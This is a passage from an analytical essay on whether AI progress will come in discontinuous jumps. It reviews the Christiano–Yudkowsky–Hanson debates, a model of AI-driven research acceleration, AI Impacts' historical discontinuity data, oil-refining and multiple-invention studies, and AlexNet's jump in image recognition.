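The new idea changes the slope of the curve more than its height. When it takes the lead in year 4, the best available technology improves by only 20 percent, but from then on it doubles every year. Forecasters who followed the new idea as well as the best technology could have predicted this change in year 2, while those who followed only the best technology will be badly wrong about year 5.

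If the developers hide the new technology until year 6, that warning disappears, and the public sees the best level go from 161 to 640 in a single step, more than 14 years of progress at the old rate. Nothing unusual happened inside the laboratory that year. Christiano accepts that private projects can cause such surprises, for example after 20 person-years of unannounced work, but he expects them to become smaller relative to AI as the field grows.

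Two objections to his reply remain. First, a researcher may have good reasons for optimism that she can't quickly convey to investors, so even a rich and well-run field can miss a promising approach for a while. Second, people can track a new technology's progress only once it exists. Someone projecting the speed of horses in the nineteenth century would have learned nothing about cars. In 2021, Christiano himself thought AI was reasonably likely to look quite different within 20 years, but unlikely to within five.

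Successful startups are poor evidence for either side unless one also counts the failures. Many small teams believe they have a decisive insight, and most are wrong. Measuring how much of a lead today's AI companies get from their private methods is more useful than citing stories about other industries.

### AI that does AI research

Human researchers have done most of the work of improving AI so far, and their abilities hardly change from year to year. If AI speeds up AI research, each advance makes the next one easier, and progress could become extremely fast. AI Impacts notes that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, because each step would be only a little faster than the last.

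Suppose a laboratory takes a month to improve its system by 10 percent, and each further 10 percent improvement takes 5 percent less time than the one before. After a year it has made about 18 improvements, compared with 12 at the original pace. After 19 months it has made 58. In theory, the pace becomes infinite at 20 months, even though no single improvement is larger than 10 percent.

Growth can be smooth and still very fast. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, and he expects this to happen. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year. World output now grows by roughly 3 percent a year and doubles about every 25 years.

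AI Impacts responds to the feedback argument by observing that positive feedback loops are common but very rarely run far enough to dominate everything else. Christiano responds that some AI will be mediocre at improving AI before any AI is great at it, so people will see the acceleration begin.

Yudkowsky answers Christiano with an analogy to a nuclear reactor, where each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons lead to 999 new ones, the reaction dies out, but if they lead to 1,001, it grows about 22,000-fold over 10,000 generations. A tiny change in the multiplication factor can thus completely change the outcome, and the stage of mediocre self-improvement might last only a month. Astral Codex Ten found this unconvincing. The loop had arguably begun already, since tools such as OpenAI's early coding model Codex made researchers slightly faster, and a sudden acceleration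 would require a long stretch in which better tools bring almost no further benefit. The more recent essay *Lossy self-improvement* similarly argues that self-improvement does not lead to a fast takeoff, although it describes coding assistants as abruptly changing engineering and research jobs.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, works out where the threshold might lie. The model asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware stayed fixed. It gives the growth rate of AI technology as

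growth rate = δ · R^λ / A^β.

Here A is the level of the technology, R is research output and δ is a constant. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers may duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Progress accelerates only if better AI raises R^λ faster than it raises A^β.

Better AI can raise research output by taking over more kinds of research task, which Tadepalli calls capability, or by doing more work per unit of computing on tasks it already handles, which he calls efficiency. Neither is enough alone, because if only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit research output. If only capability improves, the same hardware has to cover more and more tasks, and the supply of automated labour never grows.

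Tadepalli calculates a ratio for each of the two, and each ratio has to be above 1. The efficiency ratio compares the growth of AI efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, with the growth of research staff, about 2.4-fold a year. Measured in doublings, the ratio is 1.07, so doubling total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. The capability ratio uses the growth of METR's time horizons. It assumes that research tasks vary in length as METR's test tasks do, so that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work left to people. Only 46 percent of the horizon's growth counts, because the rest came from more training compute. The resulting ratio is about 3.5.

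All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli drew 200,000 random combinations from plausible ranges.

| Result | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| Both ratios above 1: self-sustaining acceleration | 49 percent |
| Only capability improves fast enough | 37 percent |
| Only efficiency improves fast enough | 7 percent |
| Neither improves fast enough | 7 percent |

Tadepalli says that 49 percent is not the probability of such an acceleration. The figure depends on the chosen ranges and is most sensitive to the growth of efficiency, for which estimates run from about 9 percent to more than threefold a year. A self-sustaining acceleration occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest.

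The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments, which could be a major bottleneck. It also excludes the possibility that AI automates all research, and it treats an AI that outperforms the best human researchers at some task only as a gain in efficiency. These omissions bias its estimates in opposite directions, so it is unclear whether they are too high or too low overall.

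The simulations do not support the idea of a single giant step, because the technology follows a continuous curve even in the draws that accelerate. Feedback could still make each yearly product a larger advance than the last, but frequent releases would divide the same progress into small steps.

### Hanson's size distribution

Economists have long studied the lumpiness of innovation, the degree to which total progress comes from a few large innovations instead of many small ones. They usually find most of the value in the small ones. Hanson sees no sign that computer science or AI differs, so he expects the same pattern there. When Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without studying human games, Hanson replied that one spectacular result should hardly change the estimate of lumpiness, just as one large earthquake is little evidence of how often large earthquakes happen.

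Hanson used citation data published in *Science* in March 2018 as evidence that fields have similar lumpiness. Some papers collect far more citations than others, and the average differs between disciplines. But dividing each paper's citations by the average for its discipline and year puts most disciplines on nearly the same curve. The curve is close to lognormal, meaning the logarithms of these ratios roughly follow a bell curve.

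The width of that bell curve determines how lumpy a field is. With a standard deviation of 1 in the natural logarithm, the top 1 percent of papers would receive about 9 percent of all citations, and with a standard deviation of 2, about 37 percent. If most disciplines share the same curve, they are equally lumpy. Hanson predicted that recent machine learning would look much like other fields, and he offered to change his mind if it didn't.

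A simple calculation can test his claim about single cases. Suppose a lumpy field has a 20 percent chance of a very large advance each year, and a smooth field has a 5 percent chance. The probability of exactly one such advance in ten years is 27 percent in the lumpy field and 32 percent in the smooth one, so seeing one is not evidence of lumpiness. Exactly three would be about 19 times as likely in the lumpy field as in the smooth one. Hanson agreed that two large advances in a row would be much stronger evidence than one.

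The citation data are the weak part of Hanson's case. He himself noticed that citations might depend on a paper's rank within its field rather than the size of its advance. The best paper of the year would then get about the same share of attention whether it was slightly or vastly better than the second best, and every field would produce the same curve. He thought this unlikely and suggested looking at the value of patents as well.

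Small contributions can also add up to a large jump in the result. On its own, none of the many improvements that led to the first nuclear bomb increased the size of the largest explosion people could cause. Together they raised it to the equivalent of about 20,000 tons of TNT. An ordinary distribution of papers could produce such a jump, so Hanson's argument is much better evidence against the ideas claim than against the trend claim.

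A more direct test is to list the changes in one successful program and measure how much each contributed. By one account, the program that beat the best human players at Arimaa, a board game designed to be hard for computers, had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. Two changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many added less. The two largest made up around 40 percent of the gain, so the contributions were uneven, but no single change accounted for most of it.

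### Crowded fields

Christiano argues mainly from incentives. When many people search for improvements, someone soon finds the cheap ones. Valuable fields attract many people, and powerful AI will be extremely valuable. He concludes that by the time anyone can build it, there should be no cheap and enormous improvement left to find. If a company can raise a large sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that merely transformed it. Christiano claims only that this is what usually happens.

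It is hard to say what counts as a field. Few people were working on heavier-than-air flight when the Wright brothers succeeded, but many had worked on flight in general, including balloons and airships. If a small group one day makes a huge jump with some Technology X, a defender of the argument can always say that Technology X was an uncrowded field, which makes the argument compatible with every possible result and therefore useless for prediction.

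Christiano and Yudkowsky ran into this problem in November 2021 when discussing an AI system called EfficientZero. It learned to play Atari video games from a small, fixed amount of play, and on average scored about 2.7 times as high as the previous best system. An earlier system from Google's laboratory DeepMind would have needed perhaps four times as much play to match it. Yudkowsky thought this contradicted Christiano's view, because DeepMind had put substantial effort into the same line of research.

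Christiano disagreed. He pointed out that few people had worked on learning from so little play, that the previous record belonged to a much smaller academic group, and that combining two existing methods would already have beaten it. He guessed that the preceding two years had brought improvements of about fourfold and twofold, so another fourfold improvement was not shocking. These are reasonable points, but he made them after seeing the result. The case counts against him if the field is "game-playing AI", but not if it is "learning Atari games from very little play".

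The two sides can test the argument if they agree in advance on how to measure progress and which spending to count. Progress is usually jumpier in a narrow field than in a broad one, where the ups and downs of many subfields partly cancel out. The field should therefore be as broad as the claim. For a claim about a system that rivals the output of the whole economy, the field is everything people do to produce that output, with trillions of dollars at stake. Christiano accepts this standard and says he would be surprised if an obscure technology rapidly overtook the best methods at a task people care a lot about, even one as broad as making money.

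Another objection, which fixing the boundary doesn't answer, is that fields become crowded because they offer many small improvements. Such fields give ordinary researchers something useful to do, whereas a field that needs one brilliant idea attracts few people because most would achieve nothing. Crowded fields would then progress smoothly even if crowding had no smoothing effect, and spending heavily on a problem that naturally advances in large steps would not make its progress smooth.

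Yudkowsky also doubts that people exploit opportunities as promptly as the argument requires. Financial markets have far more participants than AI research and much lower barriers to entry, and he complains that they still reacted late to the Covid pandemic. The crowded-field argument is a good reason to expect small steps on broad measures that many companies already pay to improve. It is a much weaker reason to expect them on a new benchmark or from an approach that almost nobody has tried.

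### Dilution in a broad capability

Tomasik argues that a broad capability is the sum of many components. A breakthrough usually improves one of them, and that one is only a small part of the whole, so the total should grow smoothly even when a component jumps. He illustrates this with an economy of 100 equally important components. One grows by 10,000 percent in a year, which makes it 101 times as large, and the other 99 grow by 2 percent:

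0.01 × 101 + 0.99 × 1.02 = 1.01 + 1.0098 ≈ 2.02.

The one-year gain, which Tomasik presents as "merely" a doubling, equals about 35 years of normal progress at 2 percent a year. About 98 percent of it comes from the single component. Measured from zero, the gain slightly exceeds everything the economy had achieved before. The example therefore satisfies both the trend claim and the sum claim, although it is meant to illustrate the opposite.

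Smaller jumps do fit his argument.

| Size of the one component after a year | Growth of the total | Equivalent in normal years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 percent | 1.5 |
| 10 times | 11 percent | 5 |
| 101 times | 102 percent | 35 |

In a simple sum, a jump in one component has little effect on the total as long as the jump is small compared with the number of components. This dilution weakens as the component's share of the total grows. After the 101-fold jump, the component makes up half of the total, so a further tenfold jump in that component would multiply the whole economy by about 5.5.

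Dilution is much stronger if the components depend on one another. A hundred times as much steel is of little use without more of everything used with it. In Tadepalli's model, research tasks complement each other in this way. The same 101-fold jump in one of 100 components would raise the total by only about 3.5 percent under his central estimate of how easily one task can substitute for another.

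But the need for complements can also lead to large jumps. If 99 components are ready and one is holding them all back, improving that one makes the rest useful. The observed jump may be very large even though most of its value comes from the other 99, so it would support the trend claim but not the ideas claim.

Some improvements avoid dilution because they affect many components at once. A better version of the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models, can help with text, speech and images. If a new method makes each of 100 abilities 50 percent better, the total also improves by 50 percent.

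Hanson also argues that a single innovation can transform a firm but rarely changes a nation's growth, because a nation combines the work of many firms. He thinks an AI with human-level skill at nearly all mental work would be more like a nation than a product, so he expects it to come from many teams. Yudkowsky accepts that world output grows smoothly for roughly this reason, but replies that a sufficiently capable AI would not need the rest of the economy and could bypass the parts that were supposed to slow it down.

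### Later verdicts on the 2008 debate

In 2023 a reviewer read about 700 pages of the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate and its follow-ups, looking for predictions that later events had tested. The table lists the clearest ones and the objections that readers raised.

| Question | Closer to the truth, according to the reviewer | Objection from readers |
|---|---|---|
| Was Cyc, a huge hand-written database of facts, a promising route to AI? | Yudkowsky, who said no | Little dispute |
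| Would AI come before computer copies of human brains? | Yudkowsky, who said yes | Little dispute, though both men were very unsure about dates |
| Could AI systems easily share what they had learned? | Hanson, who said yes | Developers still train most models from scratch |
| Would an improvement to one system help others? | Hanson, who said yes | The reviewer may have misread Yudkowsky |
| Would computing power matter as much as clever algorithms? | Hanson, who gave more weight to hardware | Algorithms have also improved very fast |

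The reviewer concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, in large part because of the question about computing power. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, but the systems that later succeeded needed enormous amounts of hardware. One reader objected that researchers in 2008 might have got quite far with the machines they had if they had been given the key papers of the following decade.

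Other readers judged the debate differently. One thought Yudkowsky's arguments had aged better, despite his dismissal of large, simple neural networks, because his other claims were easier to fix. Another recalled that Hanson had admired Cyc and expected AI to need separate engineering for many skills, which is hard to reconcile with a single network learning many skills. According to Astral Codex Ten, Hanson's position is less relevant than it was in 2008 because he expected copies of human brains to come first.

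The reviewer was unsure whether progress had come from a few large insights or many small ones, though he leaned towards Hanson's view. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes. A reader replied that the main difference was more computing power, and bet that within two or three years someone would match GPT-4 with very simple code and at most two new ideas. The two descriptions are compatible, because people may need hundreds of experiments to find the few changes that matter.

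The later debate between Christiano and Yudkowsky has produced even fewer testable disagreements. Both expected fairly steady progress for some years, and they struggled to find a question on which their forecasts differed. According to Astral Codex Ten, they eventually bet on whether an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad before 2025, which Yudkowsky thought slightly more likely than Christiano did. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind first reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025, after the deadline. Because their odds were so close, either outcome would have been weak evidence about the size of research steps.

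## How often other technologies jumped past their trend

Arguments for and against large research steps rest mostly on analogies, but the history of older technologies offers a more systematic check. Katja Grace's list of abrupt advances grew into AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group expanded until 2020. The researchers wanted a starting estimate of how often progress jumps far ahead of its trend, before considering anything specific to AI.

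### How AI Impacts measured a jump

AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions of technologies that might have jumped past their trend. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the suggestions came from questions on Facebook and Quora, a bounty for readers, and image searches for graphs that looked abrupt. About fifty have not yet been fully investigated. For the others, the researchers looked for measures with historical data, such as the pounds of cotton that one person could clean in a day, and skipped measures that nobody cares about.

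AI Impacts then converted each advance into years of progress at the earlier rate. Suppose a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, and an invention now takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate. Five of those years have passed, so AI Impacts would record a discontinuity of 95 years. If the metric had instead been doubling every 20 years, a rise from 600 to 4,800 units would be three doublings, or 60 years of progress, and the discontinuity would be 55 years.

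A researcher calculates the old rate as the average between two data points they pick, on a curve they judge to be linear or exponential. After two jumps in a row, the group usually accepts that a new, faster trend has begun. Because the method subtracts the elapsed years, a metric can stay flat for a century, catch up with its old trend all at once and still have no discontinuity.

AI Impacts calls a jump "large" if it is worth at least 100 years of progress, and "robust" if a researcher judged that the new point clearly departed from an established trend. Robustness matters because many old records are patchy. The data on book production, for example, have one point every 50 or 100 years, so a point can easily land a century away from the best-guess curve by chance.

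### The ten clearest cases

The group investigated 38 trends in 21 areas of technology.

| | Jumps of over 10 years | Jumps of over 100 years | Robust jumps of over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trends with at least one | 20 | 15 | 12 |
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Events that caused them | 63 | 29 | 10 |

*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) describes the ten events in the last column. Some caused jumps in more than one trend, but the table gives only one figure for each event.

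| Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
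| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge spans | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

On average, large robust jumps supplied about 14 percent of a trend's total progress, or 16 percent on a logarithmic scale. In trends that had at least one such jump, the average was 38 percent. So even in those trends, most progress came from other steps, though some of those were also large jumps, but in noisier data.

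Before these results, AI Impacts had written that jumps of more than about ten years of progress seemed rare on measures people care about, and it had verified around five of them. Grace concluded from the results in 2020 that such jumps were more common than she had thought, though still not very common.

The results are hard to turn into a probability for AI. Large robust jumps made up 1.4 percent of new data points, but they occurred at a rate of only about 0.1 percent a year in the average trend. If the best score on some AI measure rises four times a year, the first figure implies one such jump about every 18 years, and the second implies one about every thousand years.

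Jumps were also more common in trends that tracked a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship. These 16 trends averaged 4.6 jumps of more than ten years, while the other 22 averaged 0.7. None of the three trends in overall value had a jump, although Grace warns that these were especially hard to measure. This fits Christiano's argument that people find the easy improvements early when they care a lot about the result.

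Jumps also tended to coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Fifteen trends had a fairly sharp change of this kind, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest superconducting temperature rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace made this comparison quickly and recommends checking it before relying on it. If it holds, a forecaster who sees a jump should expect unusually fast progress to continue.

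### Explosives and telegraph cables

Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as effective as TNT. By 1945 the best explosive was 4,500 times as effective as TNT, weight for weight. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* puts this jump at around 7,000 years of progress on the earlier exponential trend. Using a linear trend, or an exponential one that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years.

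AI Impacts found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons improved explosive power per dollar at all. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton around 1920. The same explosive energy from an early nuclear bomb cost about $16,800, or $111,000 with a share of the development costs included. The comparison is rough because the TNT price leaves out the rest of the bomb. Nuclear weapons were still far better for an air force that needed to destroy a city with one aeroplane.

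AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests that the crowded-field argument may explain the difference, since people care more about the cost of explosives than about their weight. It also points out that a few years before the first bomb, even physicists generally thought such weapons impossible, so nobody had been developing worse versions. Once governments took the idea seriously, they spent heavily on it. The Manhattan Project alone cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars.

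The size of the telegraph's jump also depends on the measure. Until 1858, a message from New York to London went by ship and took about nine days. The first cable could carry 98 words in 16 hours. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* puts the cable 2,085 years ahead of the trend for a 140-character message, but a ship would still have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts also tracked a broader measure, the capacity of communication lines multiplied by the distance they cover, from 1840 to 2015 and found no jump of more than ten years.

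The transatlantic telegraph cable took its builders five attempts between 1857 and 1866. The first cable that worked failed after a few weeks, and in 1865 another snapped after more than 1,000 miles had been laid. The message-speed record includes only the two successful cables, so it shows two very large jumps and omits the work between them.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic shows how a threshold can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster for years, but they could not set a record for crossing the ocean until their range reached about 1,600 miles. When that happened in 1919, they were already about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Missiles produced another such jump in 1957, because a ballistic missile can reach another continent only if it flies extremely fast. Grace thinks a forecaster who followed rockets as well as aeroplanes could have predicted that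 jump.

### Famous inventions without a jump

AI Impacts' *Penicillin and historic syphilis trends* found no jump of more than ten years of progress in US syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015, although penicillin quickly became the preferred treatment in the 1940s, when those deaths were falling steeply. The largest departure from the trend was worth five years of progress and came in about 1940. In June 1942, the United States still had only enough home-produced penicillin to treat ten patients.

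Death counts are an insensitive measure of a new cure's effect. Peterman and Kidd's *Trends in Deaths due to Syphilis, United States, 1968—2015* puts the fatality rate of syphilis before penicillin at 10 percent within 40 years. Many people who died in 1950 could have caught the disease decades earlier, so even a perfect cure would have reduced deaths gradually.

AI Impacts therefore looked at the treatment itself. The older combination of arsenic and bismuth took about a year and had serious side effects. It cured more than 90 percent of the patients who completed it, but perhaps only a quarter did. Penicillin took about eight days, and nearly everyone could complete it. This made patients about four times as likely to complete treatment, a gain that may well exceed all earlier progress on that measure. AI Impacts still doubts that penicillin was far ahead of the trend, because the arsenic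 drug Salvarsan had brought a similarly dramatic improvement in 1910 over mercury, which killed many patients.

Other jumps were smaller than their reputation suggests. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was perhaps 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend in cotton cleaned per person, but the data are poor, and US cotton production was growing just as fast before it. Neither of the two AI trends, image recognition and computer chess, had a jump of more than ten years' progress.

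### What the results cannot show

People suggested the 38 trends because they looked discontinuous, so the sample is not representative of technology in general. AI Impacts therefore treats its figures as a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in similar trends. The limit is loose because the researchers covered only part of the history of many trends and may have missed jumps at other times.

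Errors in the data are a smaller worry for the main list of ten events. Grace expects many details to be wrong, but would be surprised if closer study added or removed more than three events. However, a single researcher judged whether each jump was robust, already knowing how the trend continued.

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) shows that the choice of curve can matter much more. Measured against linear and exponential trends, the cargo capacity of the Royal Navy's largest warships jumped more than ten years ahead eleven times between 1637 and 1876. But the same data also fit a hyperbola well, and measured against that curve, they contain no such jump. A hyperbola grows faster and faster until it reaches infinity at a definite date, in this case about 1869.

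The passenger ship *Great Eastern* was about five times as heavy as any earlier ship. Its cargo capacity was 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of the hyperbolic one. No ship could have been more than 11 years ahead of the hyperbola, because that curve rises without limit as it approaches 1869. That absurd prediction is a good reason to prefer the exponential result. No ship exceeded the *Great Eastern*'s length for 41 years, so the hyperbola was soon badly wrong, though someone forecasting in 1857 could not have known this.

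The *Great Eastern* was also a commercial failure. It never filled its holds, and its owners sold it for laying cables, including the transatlantic cable of 1866. Its record size is weak evidence of progress in carrying people and goods cheaply.

### A century at once and more than everything before

A jump of 100 years is evidence for the trend claim, but it may not satisfy the sum claim. In the example of 600 and 800 units, the new invention adds 200 units, a third of the 600 already achieved. If the metric had always risen by 2 units a year, the jump would be worth 100 years of progress, but the earlier 600 units would have taken 300 years. On a steady linear trend that starts at zero, a jump exceeds all earlier progress only if it is worth more years than the trend has lasted.

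On an exponential trend, a jump adds more than all earlier gains combined, in the metric's original units, only if it is worth more than one doubling time. A jump worth 100 years of progress on the earlier trend multiplies the level by 32 if the metric doubles every 20 years, but raises it by only 15 percent if the metric doubles every 500 years.

AI Impacts records the Washington Monument, finished in 1884, as more than 100 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, though it doesn't count this as a robust jump. The monument was so far ahead because heights had barely increased for centuries, so even a modest gain equaled a century of progress at the earlier rate. Nothing built before the Eiffel Tower in 1889 was more than 20 percent taller than the tallest Egyptian pyramid. The George Washington Bridge made a much larger gain, but it still fell slightly short of all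 earlier progress combined. Its main span of 3,500 feet added 1,650 feet to the previous record of 1,850 feet.

Most of the other robust cases satisfy both claims. For example, the highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct rose from about 30 to over 90 degrees above absolute zero, twice the gain from all earlier discoveries combined.

Measuring jumps in years of progress also makes them look larger in slow fields than in fast ones. The table shows how many years of progress a tenfold improvement equals at different doubling times.

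| Trend | Doubling time | Value of a tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|
| Explosives before 1945 | about 500 years | about 1,700 years |
| Books in Western Europe before printing took hold | 104 years | 345 years |
| The same after printing took hold | 43 years | 143 years |
| METR's time horizons for AI models | 7 months | 1.9 years |

A jump equal to ten years of progress at the trend rate would multiply AI time horizons by more than 100,000. A future AI system could therefore improve on its predecessor more abruptly than almost any technology in the investigation and still miss AI Impacts' ten-year threshold. A shorter threshold makes more sense for AI, although ten years suits technologies such as ships and bridges.

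### Gains after the first introduction

We can't tell from a jump in performance, even a robust one, how much of a technology's value came from the original idea. The economist John Enos studied this question in oil refining, where a process called cracking splits the large molecules in heavy oil into smaller ones suitable for petrol. In *Invention and Innovation in the Petroleum Refining Industry* (1962), he divides the development of each new process into two phases. The first ends when a company opens the first commercial plant, and the second covers all later improvements, such as larger plants, better equipment from other industries, and more skilled operation.

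The labour figures illustrate the difference. In 1913, the Burton process, the first commercial cracking process, took 56 hours of work to make enough fuel to move a given load a given distance. By 1922, improvements had cut this to 9.1 hours. The next process, Tube and Tank, started at 12.3 hours, more than the improved Burton process needed, and fell to 4.4 by 1938. The Houdry process, which used a catalyst, started at 4.7 hours. Fluid catalytic cracking started at 0.8 hours in 1942 and fell to 0.4 by 1955.

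Overall, labour fell by a factor of 140. The reductions within each process multiply to a factor of about 34, and the changes from one process to the next multiply to about 4. Enos's figures for the other inputs allow the same calculation.

| Input | Total reduction, 1913–1955 | From improving a process | From changing to a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 140-fold | 34-fold | 4.1-fold |
| Fuel | 13-fold | 7.8-fold | 1.7-fold |
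| Raw material | 3.9-fold | 3.8-fold | 1.0-fold |
| Capital | 2.6-fold | 1.6-fold | 1.6-fold |

Enos concluded that later improvements were economically as significant as the new processes. Judging by the table, they were often more significant, although the table leaves out the first step, from having no commercial way to crack heavy oil into petrol to having one. It may also overstate the gain from switching to fluid cracking, because that gain includes any improvements refiners made to the Houdry process between 1938 and 1942, for which Enos had no figures.

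The split also doesn't show that the two columns are dependent. Nobody had reduced the older processes to anything like 0.4 hours of labour, and refiners could make the later improvements to fluid cracking only because somebody had invented it. *Evaluation of Improvements in Petroleum Refining Technology* reports that the fluid process was no more profitable than its rivals when it was introduced in 1942, and that it realised its potential only through fifty years of improvements, though none of them equalled "the genius of the concept".

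Samuel Hollander asked a similar question about rayon, an artificial fibre, in *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965). DuPont gave him access to thirty years of detailed cost records from several of its plants. He found that technical change accounted for a very large part of the growth in productivity, and that minor changes together reduced costs more than major ones did. This is weaker evidence about the early years of a technology, when there is less to refine, because Hollander studied a single company making an established product.

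Both studies are about the cost of making existing products, such as petrol, so they don't show that small changes would also have produced an entirely new ability. But they count against judging an idea's contribution by the performance of a mature product, since that performance also reflects years of other people's work.

A launch date can also be a poor guide to when an idea appeared. Enos compared 35 other inventions, from the safety razor to radar, and found an average of 13.6 years between the invention and the first commercial use. The interval was one year for Freon refrigerants and 79 years for the fluorescent lamp.

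### Inventions made more than once

In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, which lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently. The list includes calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). Ogburn and Thomas argued that an invention becomes likely once the culture contains the necessary parts and people have a use for it.

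The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961, arguing that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought other researchers would also have made many apparently unique discoveries if they had not stopped on hearing that somebody had beaten them. He still left room for genius, describing a great scientist as someone who makes many discoveries that would otherwise have required several people.

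Enos dates the idea of running oil cracking continuously, without stopping every day or so to clean the equipment, to 1909 for three separate inventors: Joseph Adams, Jesse Dubbs and Carleton Ellis. Walter and Roy Cross had a similar idea in 1915. All four versions reached commercial use between 1920 and 1922. Refineries would probably have had continuous cracking at about the same time even if any one of these inventors had never lived.

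Suppose ten teams work independently on a problem and each has a 20 percent chance of solving it within five years. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 percent, and the chance that two or more do is 62 percent. Removing any one team lowers the chance of a solution only from 89 to 87 percent, so the winner may receive all the credit even though it made little difference to whether the problem was solved in that time.

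An idea that several people had independently may still be very valuable. Continuous cracking was useful however many people thought of it, so simultaneous invention is much better evidence of how much particular inventors and companies mattered than of how large the step was. Lists of multiple discoveries also don't count the unique ones, and they sometimes treat inventions as the same when they differ in important details. The four cracking processes used different equipment, and Enos doubts that all four inventors would have received patents under the stricter standards of his time.

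Some individuals seem to have made a large difference. Cyrus Field led all five attempts to lay the Atlantic telegraph, put in much of his own money, and kept raising more after the public lost confidence. Grace thinks he may have brought fast transatlantic communication forward by years. Telegraphs already worked on land, so his contribution was mostly persistence and fundraising.

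## What well-known AI systems took from earlier work, failures included

The papers that introduced AI systems show in some detail what each system took from earlier work, because researchers cite what they borrow and sometimes report what failed. The table covers four well-known systems.

| System | Taken from earlier work | New | Result at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, 2012 | Networks that scan images with small filters, training on graphics chips, a large set of labelled photographs | A far larger network and fast code to train it | Errors in an image contest fell from 26 to 16 percent |
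| The transformer, 2017 | A technique for finding the relevant words in a sentence, and many training methods | A translation network that relies on this technique alone to connect words | Better translations for less training |
| AlphaGo Zero, 2017 | Look-ahead search, self-play, a network design from image recognition | Search as part of the training, and no human games | 100–0 against the program that had beaten a Go champion |
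| DeepSeek-R1, 2025 | A large language model and a training algorithm | Long reasoning learned mostly from whether final answers were right | Level with OpenAI's o1 in a mathematics contest |

### AlexNet

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes AlexNet, a program that recognises objects in photographs, trained on 1.3 million images from 1,000 categories. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across an image to detect features such as edges wherever they occur. Kunihiko Fukushima published an early network of this kind in 1980, and in the 1990s LeNet used the same principle to read handwritten digits. Other groups had already trained smaller convolutional networks on graphics chips, which do many simple calculations at once. The photographs came from ImageNet, a database another team had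 released in 2009.

AlexNet was new mainly in its size. It had 60 million adjustable numbers, and Krizhevsky wrote fast code to train it on two graphics cards. The team also used dropout, which its members had only just developed. Dropout switches off random parts of the network during training, which makes it harder for the network to memorise the examples.

In the annual ImageNet contest, a program could suggest five labels for each image and made an error if none was right. The best error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010 and 25.8 percent in 2011. AlexNet reduced it to 16.4 percent in 2012. Its rivals that year had the same photographs and none got below 25 percent, so the data alone can't explain the gain.

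AlexNet was about three years ahead of its trend. The best error rate had fallen by 2.4 points in a year, and AlexNet cut it by another 9.4, which is almost four years of progress in one. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* also gives three years, or four if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate and six if it is measured by the inverse. None of these reaches the group's ten-year threshold.

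The finding is fragile because the earlier trend consists of a single step between two contests. AI Impacts itself calls the shape of the curve before AlexNet "entirely ambiguous". If the best program of 2010 had got 27.2 percent of the images wrong instead of 28.2 percent, the inverse measure would show a jump of just over ten years. A similar contest, Pascal VOC, had run since 2005, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet*. But it used different images and far fewer categories, so its results can't simply extend the curve backwards.

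Whether AlexNet gained more than all earlier work combined again depends on the starting point. It cut the error rate about four times as much as all earlier entrants together had since the first contest. But random guessing would give an error rate of 99.5 percent, and from that starting point earlier programs had already cut almost 74 points, more than AlexNet did.

### The transformer

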